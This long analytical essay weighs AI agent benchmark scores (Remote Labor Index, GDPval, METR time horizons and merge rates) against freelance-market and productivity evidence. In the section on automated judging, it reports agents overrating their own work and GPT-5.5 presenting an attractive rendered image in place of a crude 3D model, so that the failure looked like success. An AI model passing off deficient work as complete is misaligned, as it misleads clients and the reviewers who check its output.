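Here $\text{cost}(H)$ is the professional's price and $\text{cost}(AI_j)$ is the cost of running agent $j$, which counts as infinite if the agent fails. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes only the $100 one, at a cost of $5. Its automation rate is 33%, its earnings are $100 out of $1,000, and autoflation is 9.5%.

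These were the results in October 2025:

| Agent | Automation rate | Elo | Dollars earned (of $143,991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

The automation rates are too low to rank these agents reliably. Manus completed six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Elo ratings separate them better, with a 98-point gap implying that evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the ratings that agents were improving steadily, even though nearly all their work was unacceptable.

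That conclusion turned out to be right, but the October ratings are weak evidence for it. Manus had the highest rating and produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 came out. The agents also differed in their software, not just their models. Elo did show differences in quality below the threshold for acceptance, which the automation rate could barely reflect.

Manus's six successful projects earned an average of $287, less than half the average price of a project in the test, so its share of the money was only 1.2%. With so few successes, the low average could be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat an automation rate as a share of spending.

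None of the four measures includes the cost of checking whether the agent succeeded, and autoflation also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. As a rough calculation, suppose a client had given every project to Manus first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed. The six successes would have saved $1,720, or about $7 for each of the 240 attempts. The average run across all the agents cost $2.34. Subtracting that leaves just under $5 per attempt to pay for 11.4 minutes of checking, or about $25 an hour.

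The calculation favors the agent, because the evaluators could compare its work with a professional's version, which a client would not have. Even so, a client who could spot bad work quickly might have nearly broken even at a full-pass rate of 2.5%.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

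| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

A straight line through the October and February scores would have reached about 8% in November 2026. The actual rise looks more like the late jump that strict scoring can produce.

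Better models are only part of the explanation, at least up to July. The Center for AI Safety changed the test conditions considerably between the first runs and the July ones:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; other models in one of two general-purpose set-ups | Claude Code or Codex, with added control of a graphical desktop |
| Time limit | One hour by default in the desktop set-up | 24 hours |
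| Cost per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before delivery | At most an instruction to check the output | A second agent acts as a demanding client, and the first revises its work |

The July agents also had more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor for rendering. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Its announcement includes no run of an older model under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the set-up. The model clearly made some difference, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored only 6.3% and 8.3% in July. But Fable 5 had three times their budget, which the Center for AI Safety justified by the model's higher price per token.

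Better software and bigger budgets count as progress for a forecaster who wants to know what agents can do today, but they make the trend harder to extrapolate, because developers can't raise the time budget from one hour to 24 hours every few months. Bigger budgets can also make an attempt cost more than it saves. If Fable 5's successes had the average price of $633, trying it first would save about $100 per project attempted, before subtracting the cost of running the agent and checking its work. A run that used the whole $150 budget would cost more than that. The automation rate could therefore rise sixfold while the case for trying the agent first got worse, although actual spending per run may have been well below the cap.

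#### Longer projects were not harder

In the July results, success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had taken. This also contradicts the idea that scores are low because the projects are long. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against reporting time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI.

This is compatible with the argument that more requirements mean more chances to fail, because human hours may be a poor proxy for the number of things an agent can get wrong. In July, agents still could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, so a rising automation rate may not show up first in the shortest freelance jobs.

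#### An automated judge

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It set the judge's threshold so that the pass rate on four earlier models matched the human verdicts, at about 3%. On two newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
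|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it has some value for tracking progress. But people must have rejected at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 deliverables it passed, and 65% of the GPT-5.5 ones. In the floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could discover only by opening the model in the right program.

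Employers who have one agent approve another's work to save on checking could run into the same problem. As agents improve, more of their failures look like successes, and a check that worked on last year's output may miss them. Mazeika and colleagues expect human checking to take longer for the same reason. A higher full-pass rate can therefore come with a higher checking cost per project, at least until the rate is high enough to skip the check.

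### Freelance demand after ChatGPT

Demand for freelancers began to fall long before agents could finish projects like these. The best evidence comes from studies that compare work a chatbot could plausibly do with work it could not, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected the whole platform, such as a slowing economy.

Researchers from Washington University in St. Louis and New York University applied this method to 92,547 Upwork freelancers. According to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*, the number of writing jobs fell by 2% within a few months, and monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. The researchers repeated the analysis for image generators released in 2022, such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, to check that the result was not specific to one product or date.

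A second team found a larger effect on job posts. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that the team analyzed 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. Listings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to listings for manual-intensive work. The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs* reports declines of 30% for writing, 20% for coding, 17% for image creation, and 13% for social media posts and data entry. These figures seem to come from the same research.

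Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, have the longest series, which follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models.

The estimates of 2%, 7% and 21% don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. For example, a listing that nobody would have filled can disappear without anyone losing a job. The time periods and comparison groups also differ. The studies all assume that the two kinds of work would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, which may not hold if, say, marketing budgets fell more than others in 2023. If writers who lose work start bidding for other jobs, the comparison group does worse too, which makes the estimate too small.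 I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

The effect on pay is less clear. The Hustle reports that pay rates rose slightly, and Xinrong Zhu, one of the researchers, suspects that AI mainly removed short, simple jobs. That would raise the average rate even if no one got a raise. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that the Washington University and New York University study found the steepest declines among top performers, although the loss of simple jobs might suggest that beginners suffered most.

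Siddiq and Zhang's results may help explain this. In the most exposed categories, a freelancer's education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. If a chatbot lets a mediocre writer produce decent copy, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good one. Agent test scores would not have revealed this change in how clients valued freelancers relative to each other, because the tests compare AI with people.

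### Why demand fell while the automation rate was near zero

Nobody published a Remote Labor Index score for 2023 models, but the best agent of October 2025 completed only 2.5% of projects, so a chatbot from two years earlier would presumably have completed almost none. Adoption was also well under way by then. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* cites a 2024 McKinsey report that 71% of organizations regularly used generative AI in at least one business function. A forecaster who used the automation rate to measure adoption or displacement would have missed both.

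One reason is that the index leaves out writing, which had the largest fall in demand. It does so because AI was already good at writing.

The index also required an agent to finish each project alone, from one brief, without asking questions. A shop owner who needs a product description can ask a chatbot for five versions, combine two of them and correct the price. This would not count as automation under the index, because the owner did some of the work, but the freelancer has still lost the job. Time saved would be a better guide here, as long as the owner's time with the chatbot is compared with the time and money needed to hire someone.

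Evaluators reject a deliverable that is worse than the professional's, but a client choosing between a $200 logo and a nearly free one may be happy with the worse logo.

Some clients use AI and then find that they still need a person. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) describes a rise in listings for people to fix AI output, and complaints from freelancers that clients offer too little for this work. The fees for these jobs are part of the cost of repairing AI output. The 87% figure doesn't include the number of such jobs, so we can't tell from it how much of the lost work has come back.

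### Whether demand fell where agents succeeded

In October 2025, AI agents' few successes on the index were mostly in audio editing, simple images such as advertisements and logos, report writing, data retrieval, and code for interactive charts. The table compares the index with the falls in demand that The Hustle reports and with later counts from Vollna, which tracks Upwork listings. The Vollna counts appear in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026).

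| Work | In the Remote Labor Index | Demand after ChatGPT | Listings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Main writing categories left out as too easy for AI | −30% | −32% |
| Coding | Included; agents made good interactive charts but unpolished games | −20% | – |
| Images | Included; agents succeeded on some advertisements and logos | −17% | – |
| Data entry | Included; agents succeeded on some data retrieval | −13% (with social media posts) | – |
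| Translation | Included; not among the reported successes | – | −20% |
| IT and networking | No projects in the final set | – | −27% |

The Remote Labor Index results only loosely match the freelance market. Writing is at the top in both periods, as expected for work that AI could already do. The image figure also fits, although "images" includes both logos, which agents could sometimes produce, and illustrations that they could not. Audio is the most awkward gap because agents did well there, but none of these studies reports a figure for it.

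The Vollna counts are also much weaker evidence than the earlier studies, because they have no comparison group. Listings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, so something other than AI may have contributed. The 27% fall in IT and networking is hard to attribute to agents finishing projects, because that category includes a lot of work on clients' live systems.

A contract's size may predict AI's effect on freelance work better than its category does. *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (Axios, June 2025) reported Upwork data showing that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work. According to Huxiu, Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of 2026, entry-level listings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all listings.

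More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost under $500, so agents were failing at contracts of the same size as those clients had stopped posting. The July results also showed that agents were no better at short projects than at long ones. Clients most likely stopped posting small contracts because they can do many of them with a chatbot, and because work such as a product description is easy to check and a mistake in one does little harm.

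### Larger projects and AI-related work

AI has also created work on the same platform. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* summarizes a study that OpenAI and Upwork released together on November 10, 2026. The study compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do, and tracks how job posts change as AI use grows. Its main findings are that demand is shifting between services, clients are combining skills in new ways, and AI-related projects are larger.

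MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures, which run to April 2026. Compared with other posts from the same month and the same subcategory of work, AI-related posts had:

- fixed-price budgets about 52% higher
- posted hourly rates only 1.5% higher
- about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, for hourly contracts that led to paid work

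The extra money therefore seems to come from longer projects, with almost no premium per hour. By contrast, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* reports that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than those who do not. Much of that premium probably reflects the kind of work, since building software pays more than data entry with or without AI. The joint study removes this difference by comparing similar work.

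The joint study's comparison shows only an association, as MakhanaMornings notes. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to mention AI. The comparison also provides little evidence about displacement, because the study counts posts and a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't write one.

Upwork (2026) reported similar growth for the third quarter. Clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, which was 55% more than a year earlier and about 12% of their total spending of $914 million. Spending per contract rose by 9% to a record.

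An average like this can rise simply because small contracts disappear. In a market with 100 contracts at $100 and 100 at $1,000, the average is $550. If 20 of the small ones disappear, the average rises by 9%, to $600, even though no contract has grown and total spending has fallen by 2%. On Upwork, some of the growth was real, since the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7%.

By the same arithmetic, a platform can lose many jobs but little revenue if the lost jobs are cheap. In the Remote Labor Index, the cheaper half of the projects cost no more than $200 each and account for at most about a sixth of the total cost. Total spending on a platform is therefore a poor measure of the effect on beginners who depend on such jobs.

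The careful studies end too early to show whether the recent jump in the automation rate had an effect. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when the best published score was about 4%, and the price and hours data in the OpenAI and Upwork study end in April. Upwork's third-quarter figures cover the months after Fable 5 reached 15.8% and show no collapse in spending, but they have no comparison group and predate the 41.3% score. If whole-project completion drives displacement, the next studies should find demand falling in animation, architecture and product design, where clients previously could not get acceptable results from a chatbot.

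## GDPval and the hours left after checking

Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index took about 11 minutes to decide whether a client would accept an agent's work. On GDPval, where most deliverables are documents and spreadsheets, graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a task. OpenAI also published how long experts take to do the same tasks by hand, so the two figures can be used to estimate how much time an agent saves after subtracting the time spent checking its work.

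### How experts compared the work

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks were at least 60% digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, any reference files, and the professional's own deliverable. The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation.

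A GDPval request contains all the context an agent needs. The agent has no client to question, and the test leaves out work that depends on private data or a company's own software.

Another professional from the same occupation grades the outputs by reading the request and ranking the unlabeled deliverables. In the original runs, each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Graders could sometimes have guessed which version came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

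In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, which Brand and Burnham split into 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2 had almost the same total, 71%, but only 50% wins, so models with similar combined rates can differ considerably in quality. In April, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 listed 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A little of the rise may be due to some tasks becoming easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over.

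OpenAI's later launch tables do not continue the series. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports Elo ratings on GDPval-AA, a version from Artificial Analysis judged by language models. The tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval score at all.

The Elo ratings can't be reliably converted back into win-or-tie rates. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts human work at about 1,000 on the scale OpenAI used in July. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 would then give it about a 95% chance of beating the human version, ten percentage points more than human graders gave it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 962 would give it 45%, whereas human graders gave it 67.3%. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, but its fixed point is another model, so it offers no comparison with people.

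### What a win leaves open

In one GDPval task, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan. The plan must label each player's microphone and monitor speaker, number the monitors counterclockwise from stage right, and show a connection box for the bass player's accordion. Suppose the professional numbered the monitors clockwise, while the model numbered them correctly but left out the accordion box. A grader might reasonably prefer the model's plan, which would count as a win for the model even though the plan still lacked a connection the bass player needs.

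Graders may also give a lot of weight to appearance. Claude Opus 4.1, which was strongest on formatting and layout, came first, ahead of GPT-5, which was strongest on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 14% on plain text but 45–48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Different occupations use different formats, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. Brand and Burnham worry that OpenAI has not explained how it got graders to judge as a paying customer would.

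Scores are much lower on tests where an output must meet every requirement. Surge AI's GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long documents, written by physicians, attorneys, bankers and other professionals. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and an answer earns credit only if it meets all the criteria for its task. OpenAI's July table lists a GDP.pdf score of 26% for GPT-5.5, which had the 84.9% win-or-tie rate on GDPval. The tasks also differ, so the scoring rule explains only some of this gap.

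A win-or-tie rate can also understate how much of a model's work is usable. In Patwardhan and colleagues' re-grading of GPT-5's losses, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in about 23% the second expert thought the model's version was better. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If those shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its outputs were unfit for use and as many as 82% were usable, even though it won or tied only 39% of the time.

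### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times faster

Four quantities go into the time estimates. These are the averages for GPT-5:

- $H$, the time an expert takes to do the task by hand: 404 minutes
- $M$, the model's running time: about 4.5 minutes
- $R$, the time an expert takes to review the model's output: 109 minutes
- $w$, the model's win rate: 39%

$R$ is the checking time, written as $C$ in the bookkeeper's formula. Patwardhan and colleagues define $w$ as the share of outputs that graders rated better than the human's. But CoinGeek reports that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the time, so the 39% almost certainly includes ties.

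The simplest comparison divides $H$ by $M$. For GPT-5 this gives 404 ÷ 4.5, or about 90. The cost ratio is 474, because an expert's time costs $361 per task and the model's run costs less than a dollar. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) summarized such ratios as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" and noted that they exclude human oversight and the work of fitting the output into a real workplace.

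The next estimate includes the oversight. Every task takes $M + R$, and under the redo rule from the bookkeeper's example, the share $1-w$ that the model loses takes another $H$:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)H$$

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 minutes per task and works 1.12 times as fast as before. The average task costs $307 instead of $361.

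Trying the model first saves time only if the expected time is less than $H$. Subtracting $H$ from both sides and rearranging gives the break-even win rate:

$$w > \frac{M+R}{H}$$

With GPT-5's times, the threshold is 113.5 ÷ 404, or 28%. GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% was well below that. An expert who tried GPT-4o first would have needed an hour more per task than one who worked without it, even though the model ran 327 times faster than a person.

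Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps trying. If the first output is unsatisfactory, the expert runs the model again and reviews the new one, up to $n$ times, before doing the task by hand:

$$\text{expected time} = (M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

As $n$ grows, the chance of ever having to do the task by hand shrinks to nothing and the expected time approaches $(M+R)/w$. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes. The break-even win rate is still 28%, since $(M+R)/w$ is less than $H$ under exactly the same condition. Above the threshold each extra try helps, and below it each one makes things worse:

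| Model | Win rate | Running time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The last column depends on the model having the same chance of success on every try. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too harsh, because a professional would improve the instructions between tries and review faster the second time. But it is also generous, because a model can keep failing the same tasks. On APEX-Agents, the best agent failed 63% of the tasks on all eight tries. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second try would then add another review to every failure without fixing any, and the average would rise to 429 minutes, longer than working by hand.

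#### How far the estimate can move

With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and the 2025 running and review times, the one-try formula gives about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. Even with a 100% win-or-tie rate, the work would be at most 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each output. Review would also take up a larger share of the expert's working time, rising from 30% with GPT-5 to 62% with GPT-5.5.

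The break-even rate depends mostly on how long review takes relative to the work. On the Remote Labor Index, with 11 minutes of review for an average of 28.9 hours' work, the same formula gives a rate below 1%, ignoring the cost of running the agent. A real client would need longer to judge the work, but the difference in relative review time explains why a full-pass rate of 10% could be useless for financial reports and quite valuable for animation.

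GPT-5's 44-minute saving is small enough that fairly minor changes to the inputs would erase it. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but models did best on tasks of up to two hours and won less often as tasks got longer. If the tasks GPT-5 lost were 18% longer than average, the saving would be zero.

The formula also leaves out the time spent briefing the model. GDPval requests specify where to find the data and how to format the result, and someone has to write those instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. An expert who spent 45 minutes writing a full brief would lose the whole gain, although briefing a human assistant would take some of that effort too.

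Other errors may make the speed-up look too small. The working times are the experts' own estimates, and a separate table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, compared with 6.7 hours in the time analysis. With the longer figure, the break-even win rate falls to 20% and GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.24. The review time may be too long, because it includes comparing at least two deliverables and reading an unfamiliar request, which someone checking a draft of their own assignment would already understand.

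### When a failed draft is worth money

The problems in GPT-5's outputs were often too small to justify redoing the whole task. Using graders' comments, Patwardhan and colleagues found that 5.4% of the outputs left out required content and 5.1% had broken formatting, while only 2.2% had factual errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, a flaw that wouldn't justify rewriting a report from scratch.

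If the expert redid only the 18% or so of outputs that were unfit for use, the average task would take about 185 minutes. The same model in the same runs would then be 2.2 times as fast as an expert working by hand, instead of 1.12 times. This assumes the expert accepts work slightly below a colleague's standard.

A more general version replaces the redo with a repair. Let $F$ be the average time needed to make a failed output acceptable:

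$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)F$$

Patwardhan and colleagues did not time any repairs, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a task takes 400 minutes by hand, running the agent and reviewing its draft takes 105 minutes, and the agent fully succeeds 10% of the time. If a failed draft takes 150 minutes to repair, the average is 105 + 0.9 × 150 = 240 minutes, a saving of 40%. If the repair takes 350 minutes, the average at the same 10% success rate is 420 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than doing the task by hand.

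The repair time at which the agent stops being worthwhile is:

$$F = \frac{H - M - R}{1-w}$$

In the example this is 295 ÷ 0.9, or 328 minutes. Repair time matters less as the full-pass rate rises, because fewer drafts need it:

| Full-pass rate | Repair takes 150 min | Repair takes 350 min | Redo from scratch (400 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 min | 420 min | 465 min |
| 40% | 195 min | 315 min | 345 min |
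| 85% | 128 min | 158 min | 165 min |

In the top row, better failed drafts could turn a loss of time into a large saving even if the agent completed no more tasks. In the bottom row, the agent saves more than half of the time however bad its failures are, and most of the remaining time is spent on review. Forecasters therefore most need to know the quality of failed drafts when the full-pass rate is low, which is also when that rate is least informative about their quality.

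A partial-credit score can stand in for repair time under one condition. Suppose repair time is proportional to what is missing, so that a draft meeting 60% of its requirements takes 40% of the original time to finish. Let $P$ be the partial-credit score over all tasks, with passed tasks counting as 100%. The average share of work left to do is then $1-P$, and the expected time becomes:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-P)H$$

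This is the original formula with the partial-credit score in place of the win rate, so the break-even condition becomes $P > (M+R)/H$. The partial-credit score therefore predicts the time saved when people can finish a failed draft, and the full-pass rate predicts it when they have to start again.

The difference can be large. On the Near-Term tier of Agents' Last Exam, Codex had a full-pass rate of 38.1% and a mean score of 64.7%. With the illustrative times above, the average task takes 353 minutes if every failure is redone, an estimated saving of 12%, and 246 minutes if repair is proportional, an estimated saving of 38%.

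Real repairs are rarely so proportional. A report with a missing section may need only that section. A financial model that wrongly starts from last year's accounts may meet most of its formatting and layout requirements and still need a complete rebuild. Editing the write-up of GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI could not have recovered the failed runs. Some drafts also take longer to repair than to replace, because the expert first has to work out what the agent did. Researchers have timed programmers correcting AI-written code, but programmers can run the code to see whether it works, which lawyers can't do with a memo.

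### Errors that get past the reviewer

All of these formulas assume that review reliably separates good outputs from bad ones. On GDPval, two experts comparing the same pair of deliverables agreed only 71% of the time. If the second experts in the re-grading were right, the first graders wrongly rejected the model's work on about 14% of all tasks. An expert who redid those tasks would waste 57 minutes per task, averaged over all tasks, which is more than GPT-5's entire saving.

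Accepting bad work is usually the worse mistake, and a list of requirements doesn't prevent it. A legal draft can cover every required point and still cite something that is not in the documents. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In the current version, Artificial Analysis checks each deliverable against the source documents and gives it zero for any material hallucination, even if it meets every rubric item. A reviewer who checks for hallucinations also has to go back to the sources, which takes far longer than ticking off the points in the draft.

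Careless review also looks like a better model in a study that records only working time, as with Lijo's two analysts. If the expert using GPT-5 spent 30 minutes on each review instead of 109 and made the same decisions, the average task would take 281 minutes, a speedup of 1.44 times. With full review, the model would need a win rate of 59% instead of 39% to produce the same speedup.

In some jobs, careful review takes nearly as long as the work. An accountant checking a figure that depends on dozens of earlier calculations may have to repeat most of them. If review took 300 of GDPval's 404 minutes, the break-even win rate under the redo rule would be 75%. If it took as long as the task itself, no win rate would be high enough, and the agent would save time only for someone willing to check less thoroughly. The average review time of 109 minutes probably covers many tasks that are quick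 to check and some that take almost as long to check as to do, so even a model with a win rate far above the 28% threshold could waste time in some occupations.

Serious mistakes need a separate term, because they can cost more than the task itself. Let $d$ be the chance that a serious error gets through review and $L$ the time it costs later:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)F + dL$$

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves this out. In the re-grading, experts called about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is about 1.8% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed half of these catastrophic failures, the 44-minute saving would disappear once each missed failure led to about 80 hours of lost time, twelve times the length of the average task.

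People make serious mistakes too, so only the difference between their rate and the model's should count against the model. GDPval does not report the professionals' rate, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not have anyone rate the severity of flaws in the human deliverables. Hardly any mistake in an internal slide deck would do 80 hours' worth of damage, so the term makes little difference there. A mistake in a nurse practitioner's treatment plan could easily do more, so a hospital might reasonably refuse a tool that saves time on almost every case.

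## Software development: finished tasks, time saved and actual use

Software work is easy to score because a computer can run the code and test it. Researchers have applied nearly every measure to it: tasks passed, patches a project would accept, hours saved, and the share of a company's code that AI writes. Results from these measures conflict about as much for software as for other work.

### How METR computes a time horizon

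METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. To measure it, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so one very slow person has little effect on it. A model then attempts the same tasks, and each attempt either passes or fails. Where a task has a graded score, METR counts any score below a set threshold as a failure, so the model gets no partial credit.

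METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the chance that the model passes is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The slope $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the task length at which the model reaches any other success rate $p$:

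$$t = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and $\beta$ is 0.7 (an illustrative value). It passes 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take 38 seconds or less. Few tests can check the curve at the 99% level, but a manager clearly can't hand over an hour of work and skip the review just because the model has a one-hour horizon.

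The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

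The latest update adds much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour.

The 27-hour figure applies to work with a checkable answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments worse than people did.

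### Whether a project would accept the code

Most software projects also set a higher standard than passing tests. A developer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers read it and decide whether to merge it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents, most of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

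Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes to review that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, which raised a raw rate of 34% to 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing pull requests would not have been merged, and the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

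Some of the rejected patches were just badly written, but others broke something elsewhere in the project or did not fix the problem. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress toward being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a pass, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so not all the rejections were over minor flaws. Competent people also score well below 100% on a strict measure: the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, even though these averaged about 90% on the progress scale.

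Automated tests can also reject valid solutions, because, as OpenAI has pointed out, a test written to confirm one particular fix may fail a different fix that works equally well. This seems to have mattered little here. METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The merge rate doesn't measure how much work a rejected patch needs. METR estimated this in an earlier review, from August 2025, of 18 larger tasks where the human versions changed more than 500 lines on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. METR estimated that fixing the test-passing code would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time a developer would need for the whole task.

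An agent can score zero and still save time, as in the bookkeeper's near-miss batch. If a developer repaired the code that passed and wrote the rest by hand, the repairs would save two thirds of the time on 38% of the tasks, or about 25% overall. For tasks of 60 to 90 minutes, that is roughly 20 minutes each, before subtracting the time spent briefing the agent and checking its work. It is hard to tell from a test whether any saving would remain, and METR ran a trial to find out.

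### The 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks from their to-do lists, dividing big ones into pieces of an hour or two, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The work took place between February and June 2025, and METR paid $150 an hour.

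Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers, according to the trial's abstract as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

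| For a task that takes two hours without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers' prediction | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 91 minutes |
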